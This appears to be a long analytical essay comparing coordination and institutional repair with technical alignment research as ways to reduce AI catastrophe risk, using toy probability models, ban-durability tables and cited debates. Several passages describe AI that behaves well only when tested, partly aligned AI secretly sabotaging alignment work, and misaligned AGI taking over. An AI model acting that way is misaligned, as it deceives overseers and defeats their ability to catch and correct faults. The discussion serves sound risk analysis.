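If G is three years and L is two, governments have one year to use the tool before the danger arrives. If AI progress doubles in speed, G falls to 18 months, and the danger arrives before governments have adopted the tool. Faster AI does not by itself make officials approve software sooner, so advocates would have to reduce L in advance. Douglas suggests testing weaker versions now so that decision makers are ready for better ones.

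Douglas also thinks the tools that need the most users could run on less advanced AI. Tools that help the public reason would have to be widely adopted, but a model like Claude 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, might be good enough for them. International bargaining and the oversight of AI companies may need more advanced systems, but far fewer people would have to use them. He accepts that the approach fails if AI advances very rapidly.

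This is a good answer to the complaint that adoption is slow. Changing a national norm could mean winning over tens of millions of people, while two negotiating teams might have a few dozen members each. But either team can refuse, and diplomats have instructions from home, so they can't change their minds as freely as participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could. A Chinese delegation would also have little reason to trust an American company's AI mediator. One commenter made a similar point about developers in general, since it is hard to build an AI that visibly doesn't favour the company that made it. Each side could bring its own AI, or both could inspect one that neither controlled, but either arrangement would itself take negotiation.

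Tools for bargaining can start with few users, because an agreement may involve only a few leaders. But that agreement needs enough domestic support to survive the next election, so the tools may not work for long unless the public comes to understand why the agreement matters.

### What a successful trial would have to show

Most of these experiments used paid strangers in short text conversations. A stronger trial would give an AI facilitator to real committees making real decisions, such as safety boards or city councils, and compare them with committees that had a professional human facilitator and committees that had none. Researchers would measure how long each decision took, whether it looked right a year later and whether the members had kept to it. They would also have to check whether the AI was steering the members, because the donors trusted the process even while the AI was influencing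 their choices. Some committees should also face lobbyists using persuasive AI, as real committees would.

Such a trial would need about 70 committees with the tool and 70 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Córdova and colleagues found. That is feasible with city councils but not with rival AI powers, because there aren't 140 pairs of them. To test a negotiating tool, researchers would probably have to recruit experienced diplomats from hostile countries for simulated talks and let each side examine the software first.

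Verification tools would need a different test. One team could hide training runs in a data centre while a team of inspectors tried to find them within a time limit and without access to the company's other secrets. If the inspectors caught 80 percent of the hidden runs, governments could use the milder penalty in the earlier example, though they would still have to agree to admit inspectors.

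## Can social repair and alignment research replace each other?

Social repair and alignment research are substitutes if progress on one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. If inspections worked well enough for rival countries to stop building more capable AI, alignment research might seem unnecessary. The world might also seem safe without better coordination if researchers found a reliable way to align AI. In both cases, the two kinds of work would be substitutes.

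### Two simple models

Suppose researchers have a 50 percent chance of solving alignment in time, coordination has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, and neither affects the other. If humanity needs both to avoid catastrophe, its chance of avoiding it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. If either is enough, catastrophe happens only when both fail, so the chance of avoiding it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 percent.

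| | Humanity needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of success | 20% | 70% |
| With ten more points of coordination | 25% | 75% |
| With ten more points of alignment | 24% | 76% |

Improving coordination, the weaker of the two, helps slightly more when humanity needs both, while improving alignment helps slightly more when either is enough. These one-point differences hardly matter, because ten points of one may be far harder to gain than ten points of the other. The models differ much more when alignment is going well. If researchers were certain to succeed, ten more points of coordination would add ten points to humanity's chances when it needs both, and nothing when either is enough.

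The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let u be the chance that coordination would be enough without alignment, and v the chance that alignment would be enough without coordination. With the same starting figures, both succeed 20 percent of the time, only coordination succeeds 20 percent of the time, and only alignment succeeds 30 percent of the time. Humanity's overall chance is therefore

0.2 + 0.2u + 0.3v.

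More generally, if alignment has a chance a of succeeding, each extra point of coordination is worth

u + a × (1 − u − v)

points. When u + v is less than 1, this value rises as alignment improves, so the two kinds of work are complements. When u + v is more than 1, the value falls and they are substitutes. Anyone who wants social repair to replace alignment research therefore needs u to be high, which mostly means believing in a ban that lasts.

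Coordination that buys time also makes alignment more likely, so the two chances are not independent. Suppose coordination has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, and researchers have an 80 percent chance of solving alignment if it succeeds and a 30 percent chance if it fails. Their overall chance of solving alignment is then 50 percent. If the two chances were independent, both efforts would succeed 20 percent of the time and at least one would succeed 70 percent of the time. Because they tend to succeed or fail together, those figures are 32 and 58 percent.

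Coordination then looks better in both models. Ten more points of coordination add 8 points when humanity needs both coordination and alignment research, and 7 when either is enough. Raising researchers' chances by ten points, with or without a delay, adds only 4 points in the first model and 6 in the second. This assumes the delay is long enough to make a large difference to alignment research, and six weeks probably would not be.

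### Coordination without alignment

In *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, Douglas suggests that a sufficiently wise and well-coordinated society could "sidestep the alignment problem for as long as necessary". He thinks building such a society might even deserve higher priority than technical alignment. But the society would still need researchers to solve alignment while it waited, unless it never built superintelligence. Douglas thinks the two approaches are probably complementary, partly because society would need better judgement to make good use of advanced AI.

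Most people who propose a ban want it to be long but temporary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can manage the danger adequately. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop frontier AI development, but not forever. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that a permanent ban would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities" (*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*). They would consider it a poor choice even without such control, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

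A ban would also have to last a very long time. The table shows how likely it is to last if the risk of collapse is the same each year.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Almost never |

A ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year could work for a ten-year delay, but not as a permanent measure. The chance could fall over time if countries got used to the ban, as they have with some other prohibitions. But cheating may also get easier. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, governments could probably detect every relevant data centre as long as training a leading AI takes more than 100,000 chips. If better chips and algorithms halved that number every two years,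 training would take about 3,100 chips after ten years and 100 after twenty. Inspectors might find a building full of chips by its power lines, but 100 chips would fit in an ordinary office. A lasting ban would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms as well as the supply of chips.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on AI training leads to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly lift it or developers evade it, and AI can then catch up with where it would have been. A ban that governments relaxed in stages would be less dangerous than one that collapsed in a war, when each side might rush to use every chip it had.

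Even someone who trusts a ban should want alignment research to continue during it, because a ban that also stopped the research would protect the world for a while but leave it no better prepared. If the ban has a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years, there is a 64 percent chance that it will collapse sooner and humanity will depend on whatever researchers have learned by then.

### Alignment without coordination

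An alignment method protects people only from the AI of developers who use it. If ten developers build dangerous AI and each has a 95 percent chance of using the method properly, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent, and with twenty developers it falls to about 36 percent. This matters less if the first aligned AI can protect everyone from the rest, as Yudkowsky assumed in 2008. One LessWrong commenter finds that idea less plausible than it once seemed, and thinks defences must already be in place and improve faster than the means of attack. The commenter concludes that the world needs both alignment research and enforceable agreements.

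Alignment research can make those agreements easier to reach. If researchers improved the safe method until skipping it gained a developer only 0.2 points, instead of the 1 point in the original payoff table, a much smaller penalty would keep the developer cautious. If skipping it gained nothing, developers might even adopt the method without any agreement.

But AI that obeys the wrong person can also cause a catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma in which misaligned AGI would probably take over, while aligned AGI would give people new power to do enormous harm. We might avoid both with some luck, but the paper concludes that the risk is unacceptably high either way. The harm need not involve weapons. If Alice could gain by manipulating Bob, an AI's loyalty to her makes it a better tool for manipulating him.

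In a 2025 talk, the physicist Michael Nielsen went further and doubted that alignment was the right goal for people worried about extinction. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, whether or not people control it. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and is as deadly as Ebola. A well-aligned model would refuse, but other developers can build models that don't. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

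Nielsen also worries that alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities by making AI more useful and therefore easier to sell. Companies already have a commercial reason to make their products do what customers want, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a weapon that somebody might make with a competitor's model. Nielsen therefore wants more people to work on the institutions that could provide that protection.

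One reader replied that developers could align an AI to a principle such as refusing to develop technologies that human institutions can't manage. The reader added that AI could kill everyone without a new weapon if people put it in charge of ordinary robots and infrastructure and it turned against them. Nielsen does not deny that this could happen. His argument is a good reason to think alignment is not enough, but a weaker reason to stop working on it, because institutions that controlled every weapon would still have to deal with AI that nobody could control.

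Michael Dickens has a similar concern but reaches a different conclusion. In essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, he lists problems that would remain after researchers solved alignment, including misuse, AI-assisted coups, mass unemployment, the treatment of animals and AI systems, and moral mistakes. He thinks getting even one badly wrong might ruin the future, and he doubts that people can solve them all within a decade. He thinks a global pause would be hard to achieve, but easier than solving every problem without one.

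Suppose humanity must solve six such problems and has an 80 percent chance of solving each in time. Its chance of solving all six is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. Completely solving one raises this to 33 percent. If a pause raised the chance for each problem to 95 percent, the overall chance would be 74 percent, so a campaign with a 20 percent chance of achieving a pause would add about 9 points. On these invented figures, the campaign would help more than completely solving any one problem if its chance of success is at least 14 percent.

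But the calculation treats the problems as independent, and a single aligned AI might help with all of them. One commenter argued that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem that people can. Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, because people can't easily judge philosophical answers when they train it. He also thinks an AI that lets its operators correct it would be dangerous, because the first person to control it might use it to seize power. But he isn't certain that campaigning for a pause is best, and he admits that people might not spend the extra time on these problems, since many hardly care about the welfare of wild animals or AI systems, for example.

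### Competition between automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, describes how companies could cause human extinction without any one of them being mainly responsible. In his scenario, software can manage companies better than people can, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another because deals are faster that way, and eventually they can run without people. They keep producing cheap goods, so regulators have trouble proving any harm. By the time people realise that these companies are pursuing the wrong goals, society depends on them too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

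Critch then varies the story so that software replaces engineers before managers, or so that the banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. It ends the same way each time because competition keeps pushing everyone towards automation. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who keep going even if one of them wanders off. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one friend to leave the group. Critch therefore recommends both reducing the pressure to compete and making each AI care about human survival, and calls the two approaches "complementary, and arguably necessary".

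Paul Christiano agreed that better cooperation would help with almost any risk, but he thought that good enough alignment would prevent the disasters in Critch's stories. An automated company aligned with its shareholders could compete just as hard and still use its wealth for their benefit, which would include not letting them suffocate. Because the shareholders in the stories eventually lose even their profits, Christiano concluded that people must have accepted poorly aligned systems in exchange for greater abilities, and that progress on alignment would make this trade less tempting.

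Critch replied that he expects companies to use a system once it is reliable enough to keep them competitive, rather than wait for alignment to be as good as possible. That may not be reliable enough to keep humanity in control. The two men's views ended up fairly close. Critch said that neither cooperation nor alignment was enough on its own, and Christiano mostly wanted to compare how much good each would do.

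Christiano's reply works best when a company's owners suffer most of the harm it does. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can gain 1 point for its owner by doing 10 points of damage, shared equally among all 1,000 owners. A perfectly loyal AI would go ahead, because its owner would gain 1 point and lose only 0.01. If every company did the same, each owner would gain 1 point and lose 10. Alignment with individual owners can't remove this problem, though it might help them negotiate a solution. Christiano expects coordination among reasonably well-aligned AI systems to be much like coordination among people, who managed to phase out CFCs.

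### Losing influence gradually

Competition might also weaken the institutions that people rely on to protect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people taking part. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their power as customers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, like one funded mainly by oil, would have less reason to please its citizens.

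Repairing one institution could increase the pressure on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would not starve, but they would depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this outcome. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this a "Phase 2" problem, which humanity faces only if it first solves alignment and prevents catastrophic misuse.

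A critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or leave a few people with enormous power. People would still own companies and land after they stopped earning wages, and aligned AI could invest the money for them. The critic also doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would let competition take away their power if truthful AI advisers warned them. Only a few people would have to agree to stop. The critic guesses that humanity as a whole is about a tenth as likely to lose power after solving alignment as to suffer either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

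That would still be a terrible result for nearly everybody, so the criticism explains who might keep power better than it shows that alignment is enough. In a related discussion, a defender of the theory imagined two groups, each with its own AI. One group tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The defender expected the first group to win. A critic answered that an aligned AI could compete just as hard, spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping people alive, and let them decide how to use what it gained.

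Their underlying disagreement is about whether human control is a small, one-time setback or one that keeps growing. If a group sets aside 1 percent of its resources once, it stays at 99 percent of its rival's size. If waiting for human decisions shrinks it by 1 percent relative to its rival every week, it falls to 59 percent of the rival's size after a year and 7 percent after five. Better alignment reduces this loss by making it safer to let AI act without asking. Coordination can stop the rival from exploiting the difference in size.

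People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests and organised opposition, so society slides towards disaster with almost no resistance. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause a major social upheaval before anyone built it. An upheaval wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, because frightened people might support a harmful response as easily as a useful one.

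Resistance would probably also work best early. Workers can strike while companies need them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose that leverage as AI replaces their members. They suggest limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI representatives that argue for ordinary people's interests. They consider the limits mostly temporary, because any country that imposed them alone could fall behind. These are tasks for social repair, and no improvement to a single AI system would accomplish them.

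### Institutions that can survive a mistake

Researchers may never make alignment perfect, so it matters how well society can handle a faulty system. Suppose developers release five generations of powerful AI, and each has a 10 percent chance of a fault that would be catastrophic if nobody caught it. If nobody catches any faults, humanity has a 59 percent chance of surviving all five generations. If regulators and companies catch 80 percent of faulty systems in time, the risk falls to 2 percent per generation and the chance of surviving all five rises to 90 percent. Without that safeguard, alignment researchers would have to make faults five times rarer to achieve the same result.

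For institutions to do this, employees would need to be able to report problems without losing their jobs, inspectors would need access to the system, and somebody would need the authority to withdraw it even if customers depended on it. OpenAI was able to pause some training after the Hugging Face break-in because people were still in control. A regulator might find it much harder to withdraw an AI that ran hospitals and power stations, unless the regulator had required a backup beforehand.

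This kind of protection also depends on alignment research. If a faulty AI behaves well whenever people test it, regulators might catch 20 percent of the faults instead of 80 percent, and the chance of surviving five generations would drop to 66 percent. Better tests would make regulators more useful, and companies would be more likely to act on the results if the regulators were better.

The critic of gradual disempowerment is fairly hopeful about mistakes that develop slowly, because people can study them as they happen and use AI to help. The critic suspects that AI that is partly aligned won't stay so for long. If it is good enough to make real progress on alignment, each generation might help make the next more trustworthy. If it isn't, progress might stall or the AI might secretly sabotage the work. Competent institutions would be especially valuable because they could hold development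 back until people knew which was happening.

### Who would enforce a lasting ban?

A society that could stop everyone from building dangerous AI might also be able to stop them from doing almost anything else. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why people might want that power anyway. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey, but one might be black, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it unless that civilization has taken extraordinary precautions.

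Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban physics research, but the secret would eventually leak or somebody else would discover it. They could confiscate batteries and glass, but some people would hide them. If even a few people wanted to destroy cities, stopping them would take constant surveillance.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing great harm, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to accept their own destruction. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent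 of the world's population. A general solution would require much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Critics have accused Bostrom of recommending a surveillance state. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that he treats the hypothesis as one reason for such measures and also discusses their dangers. Those dangers are serious because an enforcer that could watch every laboratory could also watch journalists and opposition parties, and a government with no rivals would have no outside enemy to remove it if it became oppressive. In a footnote to the uplift proposal, Douglas says the easy way to make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself is to put a dictator or a misaligned AI in charge. He considers it much harder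 to keep such a society attached to what is good.

The risk of tyranny accumulates while the world waits, much like background risk in Binder's model. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from building superintelligence is 20 percent now, but would be 10 percent after ten more years of research and 5 percent after thirty. Suppose also that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as that catastrophe. The table gives the chance of avoiding both.

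| Yearly chance that the enforcer becomes a permanent tyranny | No delay | 10-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 86% | 82% |
| 2% | 80% | 74% | 52% |

If the enforcer is very trustworthy, a thirty-year delay is better than a ten-year one. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the ten-year delay is better, and at 2 percent it would be safer not to create the enforcer at all. Better alignment research would change these figures by reducing the danger sooner, so the world would need the enforcer for less time.

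Tyranny is a risk even without an enforcer, because a government or company that built the first aligned superintelligence might gain even more power than an enforcer would have. But an agreement to slow AI could increase that risk if it left only one official project. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that international restrictions tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development, and could do more harm than good. The agreement's design therefore matters as much as its strength. Several countries could share control of the inspections, courts could hear complaints, and the inspectors' powers could expire unless governments renewed them.

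As long as dangerous AI requires enormous data centres, inspectors can count chips and check a limited number of buildings. This threatens ordinary freedom much less than searching homes and reading private messages would. But if a small office could eventually train a dangerous system, these inspections would stop working. Governments would then have to accept much more intrusive surveillance or rely on the alignment research finished by then.

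## How should work on shared causes be weighed against work on AI alone?

A shared cause is a condition that raises several catastrophic risks at once, such as hostility between powerful countries. Even if the world needs both work on shared causes and alignment research, a donor with a million dollars has to decide how much to give to each. One way to compare the two is to estimate how many percentage points each would take off the total risk of catastrophe.

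### Beckstead's case for broad work, and its limits

Beckstead argues for broad interventions with the example of someone in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants people in the future to use them well. Drafting designs would have been pointless because nobody yet knew the necessary science. In Beckstead's view, quoted on the EA Forum, it would have made more sense to become a teacher or to resist political and religious threats to science. Brian Tomasik, also quoted there, thinks an altruist in 1800 could not have guessed which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might have guessed that peace and wisdom would. Gwern Branwen adds that someone in 1500 who tried to prevent the end of the world would have spent a lifetime studying the Devil.

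These examples favour broad work when a danger is centuries away and nobody knows what form it will take. Advanced AI may be only a few years away, and researchers can already experiment on its predecessors. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so targeted work can achieve far more than it could in 1500. Choosing good broad work is also harder than the examples suggest, since a generous person in 1500 might well have given the money to a monastery.

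In his dissertation, Beckstead also sees advantages in targeted work. He thinks it reasonable to ask which specific existential risks are largest and how best to reduce them. Smaller lasting improvements are much harder to plan, so the best way to produce them may be to improve education, science or politics in general. He adds that nobody knows how far the effects of ordinary good works spread, or whether they are mostly positive. Anyone who relies on those effects is betting that they will do more for the future than the best targeted work.

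The dissertation also separates changes that alter the course of history from changes that only speed it up. Thomas Edison's light bulb is an example of the second kind, because somebody else would have invented it later. By this standard, a reform that gives a country better courts in 2035 instead of 2045 may make little difference to the distant future. But it could matter a great deal if dangerous AI arrives in 2040, so a deadline makes some temporary improvements more valuable than Beckstead's distinction suggests.

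### How much does a shared cause contribute?

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, has a way to put shared causes and individual risks on the same scale. He calls anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe a "risk factor", and anything that lowers it a "security factor". A risk factor need not be able to destroy humanity by itself. Its contribution is

P(catastrophe with the factor as it is now) − P(catastrophe with the factor as low as it could be).

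The idea of a risk factor comes from global health, where researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, across all the diseases smoking causes. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if everyone knew such a war would not happen. He puts the total risk at one in six, so great-power war would contribute about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the individual risks he examines.

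We can't add those 1.7 points to the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, because war contributes partly by raising those risks. Ord's figure also measures the effect of eliminating great-power war, which no programme can do. If a peace programme made war 1 percent less likely and the effect were proportional, it would reduce the total risk by 0.017 points. Ord therefore suggests looking at how much the total risk changes when a factor changes slightly from its present level.

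The risk of great-power war can change quickly. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that such a war seemed almost unthinkable that decade, but later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to one. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* considers the risk very difficult to reduce, but says that in the best case, better international cooperation would make several dangerous technologies safer.

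### The break-even rule

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent from AI and 5 percent from everything else, or 15 percent in total. A broad programme cuts every risk by 1 percent of its size, and a targeted programme of equal cost cuts AI risk by 2 percent of its size.

| | From AI | From other risks | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad programme | 0.10 points | 0.05 points | 0.15 points |
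| Targeted programme | 0.20 points | None | 0.20 points |

The targeted programme reduces the total risk more, although the broad one reduces every risk. Adding the risks together slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts cases where more than one catastrophe would happen. If the risks are independent, the total is 14.5 percent, and the targeted programme still removes more of it (0.19 percentage points, against 0.14 for the broad one).

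For a general rule, let A be the risk from AI and O the risk from everything else. The broad programme cuts each risk by a proportion b, and the targeted programme cuts AI risk by a proportion t. The broad programme does more good when b × (A + O) > t × A, or

b / t > A / (A + O).

Broad work is therefore better than targeted work when b/t, the ratio of their proportional effects, exceeds AI's share of the total risk. Here b/t is a half and AI's share is two-thirds, so targeted work is better. The broad programme would have to cut every risk by more than 1.33 percent to do better.

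The calculation so far assumes that the broad programme works in time. If it has a 30 percent chance of taking effect before advanced AI arrives, its expected reduction in AI risk falls from 0.10 to 0.03 points. Its total falls to 0.08, less than half of what the targeted programme achieves. The table shows how large b must be to match a targeted programme that cuts AI risk by 2 percent.

| AI's share of total risk | Broad work certain to be in time | 30% chance of being in time |
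|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 67% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 4.9% |

The 60 percent row matches Ord's estimates, since *Critical review of The Precipice* notes that he attributes about ten percentage points of his one-in-six total to unaligned AI. The calculation assumes that a late programme can still reduce other risks. If advanced AI would either destroy humanity or end those risks, a late programme would achieve nothing, and the total would fall further, from 0.08 to 0.045 percentage points.

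These probabilities are rough guesses. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord relies heavily on expert intuition, and it finds no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. But the rule depends only on AI's share of the total risk, so halving or doubling every risk wouldn't change the choice. An error that affects the estimate for AI more than the others could reverse the choice.

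### The 2022 disagreement

The rule can partly settle a 2022 forum exchange about whether coordination should come first. One writer claimed that coordination would always have a larger effect than direct work on AI. That is true only if coordination cuts every risk by at least as large a proportion as direct work cuts AI risk. If it cuts each risk by less, as the sceptical writer assumed, the answer depends on AI's share of total risk.

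The table gives an invented example of each of the sceptic's three reasons for reconsidering, with the other figures as they were.

| Finding | Assumed change | Broad work removes | Targeted work removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.15 points | 0.20 points |
| AI is less dangerous than it seems | AI risk is 2% | 0.07 points | 0.04 points |
| Alignment research is further along | Targeted work cuts AI risk by 1% | 0.15 points | 0.10 points |
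| AI is very dangerous and nobody can align it | AI risk is 50%, and targeted work has no effect | 0.55 points | Nothing |

Coordination looks better both when AI is less dangerous and when it is far more dangerous, but in the last row this is because alignment research can't succeed. If AI risk were 50 percent and targeted work still cut it by 2 percent, targeted work would remove one percentage point, compared with 0.55 for broad work. The last row also assumes that broad work is as effective as before, which probably requires an agreement not to build the AI at all.

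The two writers also disagreed about how much certainty matters. The supporter of coordination asked whether anyone would choose a button with a 10 percent chance of addressing existential risk over one with a 100 percent chance. The sceptic answered that the size of the effect also matters. A button with a 10 percent chance of cutting the risk by 10 percent gives an expected cut of 1 percent, which is better than a button certain to cut it by 0.1 percent.

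The rule also leaves out any suffering that coordination might relieve today. Someone who values that relief should count it separately rather than assume that work which helps people now is also the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

### What do priority scores hide?

In McLean's fictional dialogue, Diego scores work on culture with a framework that many effective altruists use to compare problems. He gives it 10 out of 10 for scale, 9 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability, for a total of 21 out of 30, which looks respectable.

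But the framework's three factors should be multiplied, because their product is the good done per extra dollar. Scale is the good done by solving some share of the problem, tractability is the share solved for a given percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents. Adding the scores would rank a problem with 8, 6 and 4 below Diego's (18 to 21), but multiplying them would rank it above (192 to 180). Diego's 2 for tractability also matters more than it seems, since changing it to 1 would halve the result.

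Even multiplying scores works only if a 10 means five times as much as a 2, and the real differences may be far larger. If culture were a thousand times harder to change than a research field, scores from 1 to 10 couldn't represent that difference.

Diego's neglectedness score depends on whose work he counts. He guesses, without having run the numbers, that at least ten times fewer people work explicitly on the metacrisis than on alignment. But millions of teachers, diplomats, judges and journalists already work on the problems he wants to fix, and Ord estimates that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. If we include schools and courts in the scale of the problem, we also have to include their budgets when we score its neglectedness.

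A broad enough problem will always score high on scale. "Modern culture" scores higher than "distrust between AI developers" because it includes more problems, but donors can only fund particular projects. It is better to score the project, and to estimate separately whether it will work before advanced AI arrives, because none of the three scores accounts for timing.

Ord proposes that when people have no idea which risks are more tractable, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he barely tries to estimate tractability, and that the original source for this rule states it as a conjecture, without a proof.

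The rule follows if every doubling of the money spent on a risk cuts that risk by the same small proportion. The good done by the last dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already spent on it. Money does the most good overall when this ratio is the same for every risk, so if AI is a 10 percent risk and the other risks total 5 percent, AI should get twice as much. If the other risks were three times as tractable as AI, they should get 60 percent of the money. The critics think biological risk is more tractable, because scientists understand it well and the remaining problems are mostly engineering and regulation.

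### Crowding and the chance of doing harm

Under the same assumption about doubling, adding 100 people to a field of 300 does almost nine times as much good as adding them to a field of 3,000. An extra alignment researcher therefore probably does much less good than one did in 2022, when the field was smaller, unless automated research has created new work that needs people. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd still counts only thousands of people working full-time on any of his priorities, compared with more than 100,000 trying to bring advanced AI sooner.

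General civic work is far more crowded than work on AI, but parts of it can still be neglected. A country may spend billions on schools and almost nothing on teaching officials how to respond to a faulty AI system. Todd considers the shortage of people in government who understand AI especially pressing.

Todd also warns that every intervention could easily make things worse. Suppose each programme either works as planned or does an equal amount of harm. If the chance of harm is h, the expected benefit is multiplied by 1 − 2h. A broad programme with a 30 percent chance of backfiring would then remove an expected 0.06 points instead of 0.15, while a targeted programme with a 10 percent chance would remove 0.16 instead of 0.20.

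Broad work may be more likely to do harm than work on AI alone, because its effects pass through so many people. For example, Ord lists economic stagnation as a risk factor, but doesn't know whether faster growth would be good or bad. One reader thought growth probably makes the world safer, but was far from sure, because it also speeds up dangerous technology. If growth has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is only a fifth of what it would be if growth were certain to help. Ord thinks people who care about the long-term future should do something more direct.

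A small chance of harm is a poor reason to reject a programme. Better shelters might make leaders slightly more willing to risk a nuclear war, but Ord expects such reactions would usually cancel only part of the protection.

*A critique of The Precipice* proposes spending on resilience before trying to reduce specific risks, since nobody can foresee every danger. Stores of food and medicine would help survivors of many disasters, but would help much less against a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of the survivors. A donor who thinks AI is most of the risk therefore has less reason to start with resilience.

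### When is each kind of work most useful?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord discusses when people should do different kinds of work against existential risk. One reason to wait is "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see it, so those who start early may choose the wrong risk or the wrong method.

Other work is more valuable early. Changing direction helps more before people have gone far in the wrong direction, and skills are useful for longer if people learn them sooner. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to happen in sequence also needs an early start, but he was least sure how much this mattered. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

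In 2014, surveys of experts suggested that most AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on strategy, training and growth, and doing more research on specific risks after that. He thought research on specific risks done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much.

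That decade is now over, and the predicted dates for AI are much closer. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year becomes about six times larger in ten years, but only 1.7 times larger in three. Social repair resembles the general-purpose work that Ord wanted to do early, because stronger institutions can help against whichever danger appears. The case for it is therefore weaker in 2026 than it was in 2014, even for someone who still expects the same eventual benefits.

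Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive. If AI comes late, other people will probably have time to help, but if it comes soon, only work already under way will count. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2045 should therefore give more weight to 2028.

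### From civic repair to technical alignment

Beckstead described broad and targeted work as the ends of a spectrum. He put improving education for talented young people near the broad end, stopping an asteroid near the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in between. Work that might help with AI can be placed on the same spectrum. The waiting times in the table are judgements.

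| Work | Risks it might reduce | Likely wait before it affects AI |
|---|---|---|
| General civic repair, such as better schools or more public trust | Nearly all | Decades |
| Better relations between great powers | War, and several dangerous technologies | Years to decades |
| Training officials to understand AI | Mainly AI | One to several years |
| Agreements to slow AI, with verification | AI | Months to years, once governments want one |
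| Outside testing and better security at AI companies | AI | Months |
| Technical alignment research | Misaligned AI | Months for current models, unknown for superhuman ones |

The best choice may be something between work on shared causes and alignment research, such as an AI inspection agreement. It can work without a whole country first becoming more trusting. Comparing it with alignment research depends only on how much each would cut AI risk and how likely each is to work in time. AI's share of total risk doesn't matter here, because the agreement reduces only AI risk.

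### A portfolio for different timelines

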